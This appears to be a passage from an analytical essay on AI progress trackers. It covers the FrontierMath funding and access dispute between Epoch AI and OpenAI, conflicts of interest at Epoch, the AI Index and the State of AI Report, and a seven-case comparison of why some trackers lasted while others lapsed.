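Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used the data to guide the development of o3 at all. Critics asked Epoch to get the agreement in writing, though one contributor doubted anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept it.

Some of them also pointed out that a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. It can test many versions of a model and keep whichever does best. Suppose that a company tests 20 versions on 250 problems, that each version would average 10 per cent in the long run, and that chance affects each result separately. The standard error is about 1.9 points, and the best of 20 results will typically be about 1.9 standard errors above the average:

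10 + (1.9 × 1.9) ≈ 13.6 per cent

The published score would be more than a third too high, even though no version was trained on the answers. In practice, the versions would tend to solve the same problems, so the effect would be smaller.

The obvious safeguard was a set of problems that OpenAI had never seen. In reply, Besiroglu implied that Epoch already had one, but its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that his team was still developing it and had not yet verified OpenAI's score. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that even the finished set would not qualify, because OpenAI would own the problems and receive their wording. A company with the wording could have mathematicians work out the answers in advance. Epoch's arrangement therefore made cheating harder and more expensive, but did not rule it out.

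None of this is evidence that OpenAI cheated, but it did damage because outsiders had to take the company's word for the score. An independent benchmark is supposed to make that unnecessary. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, conceded much of this in *What is Epoch?* (2025), writing that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in the results for its models.

### What Epoch changed

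In January 2025 Epoch promised to tell all future contributors, before they agreed to take part, who was paying and who could see the problems. It also promised to publish this information. In June, Sevilla added that Epoch would keep ownership of its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them, either by publishing the problems or by charging every company for access on the same terms.

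These promises came too late to apply to FrontierMath. OpenAI commissioned a harder set of 50 problems, Tier 4, and was again the only AI company with access. But Epoch held back a larger share this time, keeping 20 of the 50 problems in a private set, compared with 50 of the original 300. FrontierMath's main page now carries a notice about OpenAI's funding and access.

A later evaluation shows how paid testing can work better. Google DeepMind hired Epoch to test a system that helps mathematicians with research. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch's staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers themselves, and that the system's developers did not see the problems or the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, a record at the time.

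The blind test addressed leaks, but it did not make the scores comparable. Epoch normally stops a model after a million tokens, whereas Google DeepMind set no limit on how much text its system could generate. A competing system without a limit might also have scored higher.

In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath that corrected 135 faulty problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems, a month after *AI co-mathematician* appeared. Epoch lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 work for OpenAI, so OpenAI, whose access caused the dispute, may also have paid to find the errors.

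### Epoch's other clients and its shares

Epoch AI has worked for most of the leading American AI companies. Epoch reports that xAI and Google DeepMind paid it in 2025 to evaluate their models' mathematical abilities. Google DeepMind also commissioned *AI in 2030*, a report on whether the growth in AI could continue, as well as the paper that led to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch did a small pilot project for Anthropic in 2024. Its clients outside the industry include the investment firms Sequoia and Bridgewater.

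Epoch says in its defence that it keeps full editorial control over anything it can publish, and that it charges at least as much as commercial consultants and spends the profits on free research. Dealing with these companies also gives it feedback it would not otherwise get. In 2025 Sevilla was hesitant about testing unreleased models, because a confidentiality agreement might prevent Epoch from sharing what it learned.

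Editorial control protects a project's conclusions from a funder's influence better than it protects its choice of questions. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch concluded that the industry could probably overcome the obstacles to further growth in computing. Google DeepMind had an obvious interest in that subject, even if it had no influence over the conclusion. The Capabilities Index is less worrying because Epoch publishes its method and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, is made by Anthropic, a competitor of Google.

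Philanthropy pays for much more of Epoch's work than AI companies do. Of the $10.3 million that Epoch raised from donors and clients in 2025, almost $10 million came from the donations it lists for that year. The remainder looks too small for 13 commissioned projects, so Epoch may have counted part of a large grant in another year, which leaves the exact share from AI companies unclear.

Epoch also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor companies. It argues that the shares will rise if AI becomes more important, giving it more money when its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge, but it means that Epoch gains when investors become more optimistic about AI, and some of those investors read its forecasts. Its funders page gives no figure for the holding, so readers can't judge from it whether the conflict is trivial.

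Donors can have views about AI as well. Coefficient Giving supported Epoch because it was concerned about the risks of advanced AI, and evidence of rapid progress makes that concern look more urgent. The two organisations also have personal ties. Tom Davidson, who sits on Epoch's four-member board, was advising Epoch in 2022 while he worked for Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. Epoch responds that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI is good for the world, and that it neither lobbies nor recommends policies. Its clients also want different things, so it is harder to please them all with one slanted result.

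### The AI companies behind the Index

The AI Index has a similar conflict. It compares models from Google and OpenAI, which have both supported it. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI lists four of the 18 steering committee members with positions at companies that develop AI models: Jack Clark at Anthropic, James Manyika at Google, Juan Carlos Niebles at Salesforce and Yoav Shoham at AI21 Labs.

Stanford HAI calls the Index "independent" and argues that neutral measurement is especially necessary when so much data comes from organisations with a stake in AI's success. The 2026 edition criticises leading developers for their secrecy, which is better evidence of independence than the label itself. However, outsiders cannot tell which criticisms the committee considered and left out.

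The Index and Epoch are not independent of each other either. The Index uses Epoch's list of notable models, so if the two agree on the number of notable models, neither confirms the other's count. The Index has also paid Epoch for research, and OpenAI and Open Philanthropy have given money to both.

### Three comparison cases

The main trackers differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why some lasted. Three smaller projects help narrow down the possible reasons.

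Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded the research project AI Impacts in 2014 to answer questions about the future of AI. It was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and had four full-time staff in October 2023. According to its website, the project organised its findings as a collection of posts that it meant to revise continuously.

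AI Impacts' best-known work is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart later published the results with colleagues in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

AI Impacts has since slowed almost to a halt. Its blog had frequent posts in 2024 but only one between mid-December 2024 and January 2026, in which Grace answered common questions about the 2023 survey. In the eight years to July 2022, the project had received a little over $950,000 from four main funders, about half of Epoch's first grant. One of those funders, the Future Fund, collapsed later that year along with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. The collapse may have contributed to the slowdown, but AI Impacts still had four employees a year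 later.

The State of AI Report has appeared every year since 2018, and Nathan Benaich published the ninth edition on 8 October 2026. Benaich, who has been investing in AI companies since 2013, calls it a "labor of love". His firm's publishing arm, Air Street Press, produces the report.

Benaich's conflict of interest is more direct than Epoch's. In presenting the 2026 edition, he argues that robotics is close to a breakthrough and cites what he has seen through his investments in Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey. He at least discloses the investments alongside the claim. The grades he gives his old predictions also help readers check whether his optimism is justified. The full record is a better guide than his introduction, which mentions only three predictions, all of them correct.

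The same business interest may help explain why the report has lasted. It is free and presumably makes Benaich better known among the founders and investors he wants to meet, which would give him a reason to write it even without a grant.

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published OpenAI's compute estimates in 2018. OpenAI last extended the series in November 2019, when it added older systems, and Amodei left the following year to co-found Anthropic. OpenAI has grown enormously since then, so a lack of money does not explain why the series lapsed.

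However, OpenAI's interests had changed, which may be why it stopped updating the chart. It has not given a reason. In 2018 DeepMind held the record for training compute. By 2023 a complete chart would have had to include OpenAI's own GPT-4, whose training compute it was keeping secret. Epoch could publish an estimate, but OpenAI knew the real figure and could hardly have published a guess.

### Testing the explanations

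The table compares the seven projects on six factors that might explain why some lasted. Several answers are judgements. "Central to host" means that tracking AI was a main purpose of the organisation responsible for the project.

| Project | Steady money | Paid staff | Relied on one person | Central to host | Relied on volunteers | Fixed date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Active |
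| Epoch AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Only at first | No | Active |
| State of AI Report | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Active |
| AI Impacts | Doubtful | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Nearly inactive by January 2026 |
| EFF notebook | No | Yes, part-time | Partly | No | Yes | No | Lapsed |
| Papers with Code | Yes, until 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Closed |
| OpenAI's series | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Lapsed |

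Steady money helps projects last but doesn't guarantee it, since Meta and OpenAI stopped theirs when they could easily have afforded to continue. Funding may also follow success rather than cause it, because funders prefer projects that are already doing well. Epoch's founders built their first dataset as volunteers and published their main paper four months before the first grant. Nearly half of the $47.8 million arrived in October 2026, when the database was already five years old, so that money can't explain how the database survived until then.

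Some projects with paid staff lasted and others did not. Papers with Code and AI Impacts had employees, and so did the EFF, although its two main authors had other duties.

**Relying on one person** is risky, but a project can still last. The clearest example is the State of AI Report, of which Benaich has produced nine editions. The EFF's notebook slowed down before Eckersley left, so his departure cannot have caused the slowdown. Epoch has also lost leaders, with little visible harm. Co-founder Marius Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Besiroglu and three other employees left to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

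**Fit with the host's mission** corresponds well to which projects lasted, with AI Impacts as the exception. But hindsight can make it seem that a project never fitted. In 2020, when Facebook was adding features to Papers with Code and promoting open research, most people would probably have said that the project suited the company. That fit disappeared when the company's priorities changed, so a good initial fit doesn't guarantee that a project will last.

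Reliance on volunteers caused problems for both the EFF and Papers with Code. The EFF attracted too few volunteers, and Papers with Code had large gaps despite attracting many. However, Papers with Code closed because of a decision by Meta.

A fixed publication date seems to help a project last. Both yearly reports have survived, as has AI100 with its five-year cycle. A deadline gives the team a limited task, leaves them free for other work during part of the year, and means readers notice if an edition does not appear. A notebook or leaderboard goes out of date within weeks, and its maintainers have no clear deadline to miss. Epoch shows that a tracker can keep going without a yearly edition, but it needed 21 full-time staff to maintain several continuous data collections.

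### How much seven cases can support

No single explanation in the table fits every case, but two together do. The three active projects all seem to have had both steady funding and a host for which tracking AI was central, and the other four lacked at least one of these. This may mean that a tracker needs both, though the pattern doesn't prove it.

Seven cases are too few for that. Six features make 15 pairs, and each pair gives four possible rules, because either feature could help by being present or absent. That makes 60 rules of the form "a tracker lasts if it has A and B". If someone filled in the table by tossing coins, the chance that any one rule would fit all three survivors and none of the other four is:

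(1/4)³ × (3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.005

With 60 rules to choose from, the chance that at least one fits could be as high as 30 per cent. A match is even easier to find in the real table, because whoever fills it in already knows the outcomes and has to decide how to count doubtful answers such as "probably" and "partly".

The order of events within one project is better evidence of why it lasted or closed. Papers with Code kept the same data and the same kind of contributors until its owner lost interest, so the owner's decision is a convincing explanation for the closure. The Index outlasted several managers, so it did not depend on any one of them. Neither example shows what would keep a different project running.

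The table also favours projects that people remember. They remember the AI Index because it lasted and Papers with Code because so many researchers used it. A well-funded yearly report that stopped after two editions would probably be missing, which would make money and deadlines look more effective than they are. Small personal efforts are easy to forget too, so the State of AI Report may be a rare success among many one-person trackers that stopped.

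A fairer test would start with a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the EFF's 2017 list of the earlier collections it had taken data from. It would then look at which of those are still running, who paid for them and who did the work. The sample would be less biased, though still small.
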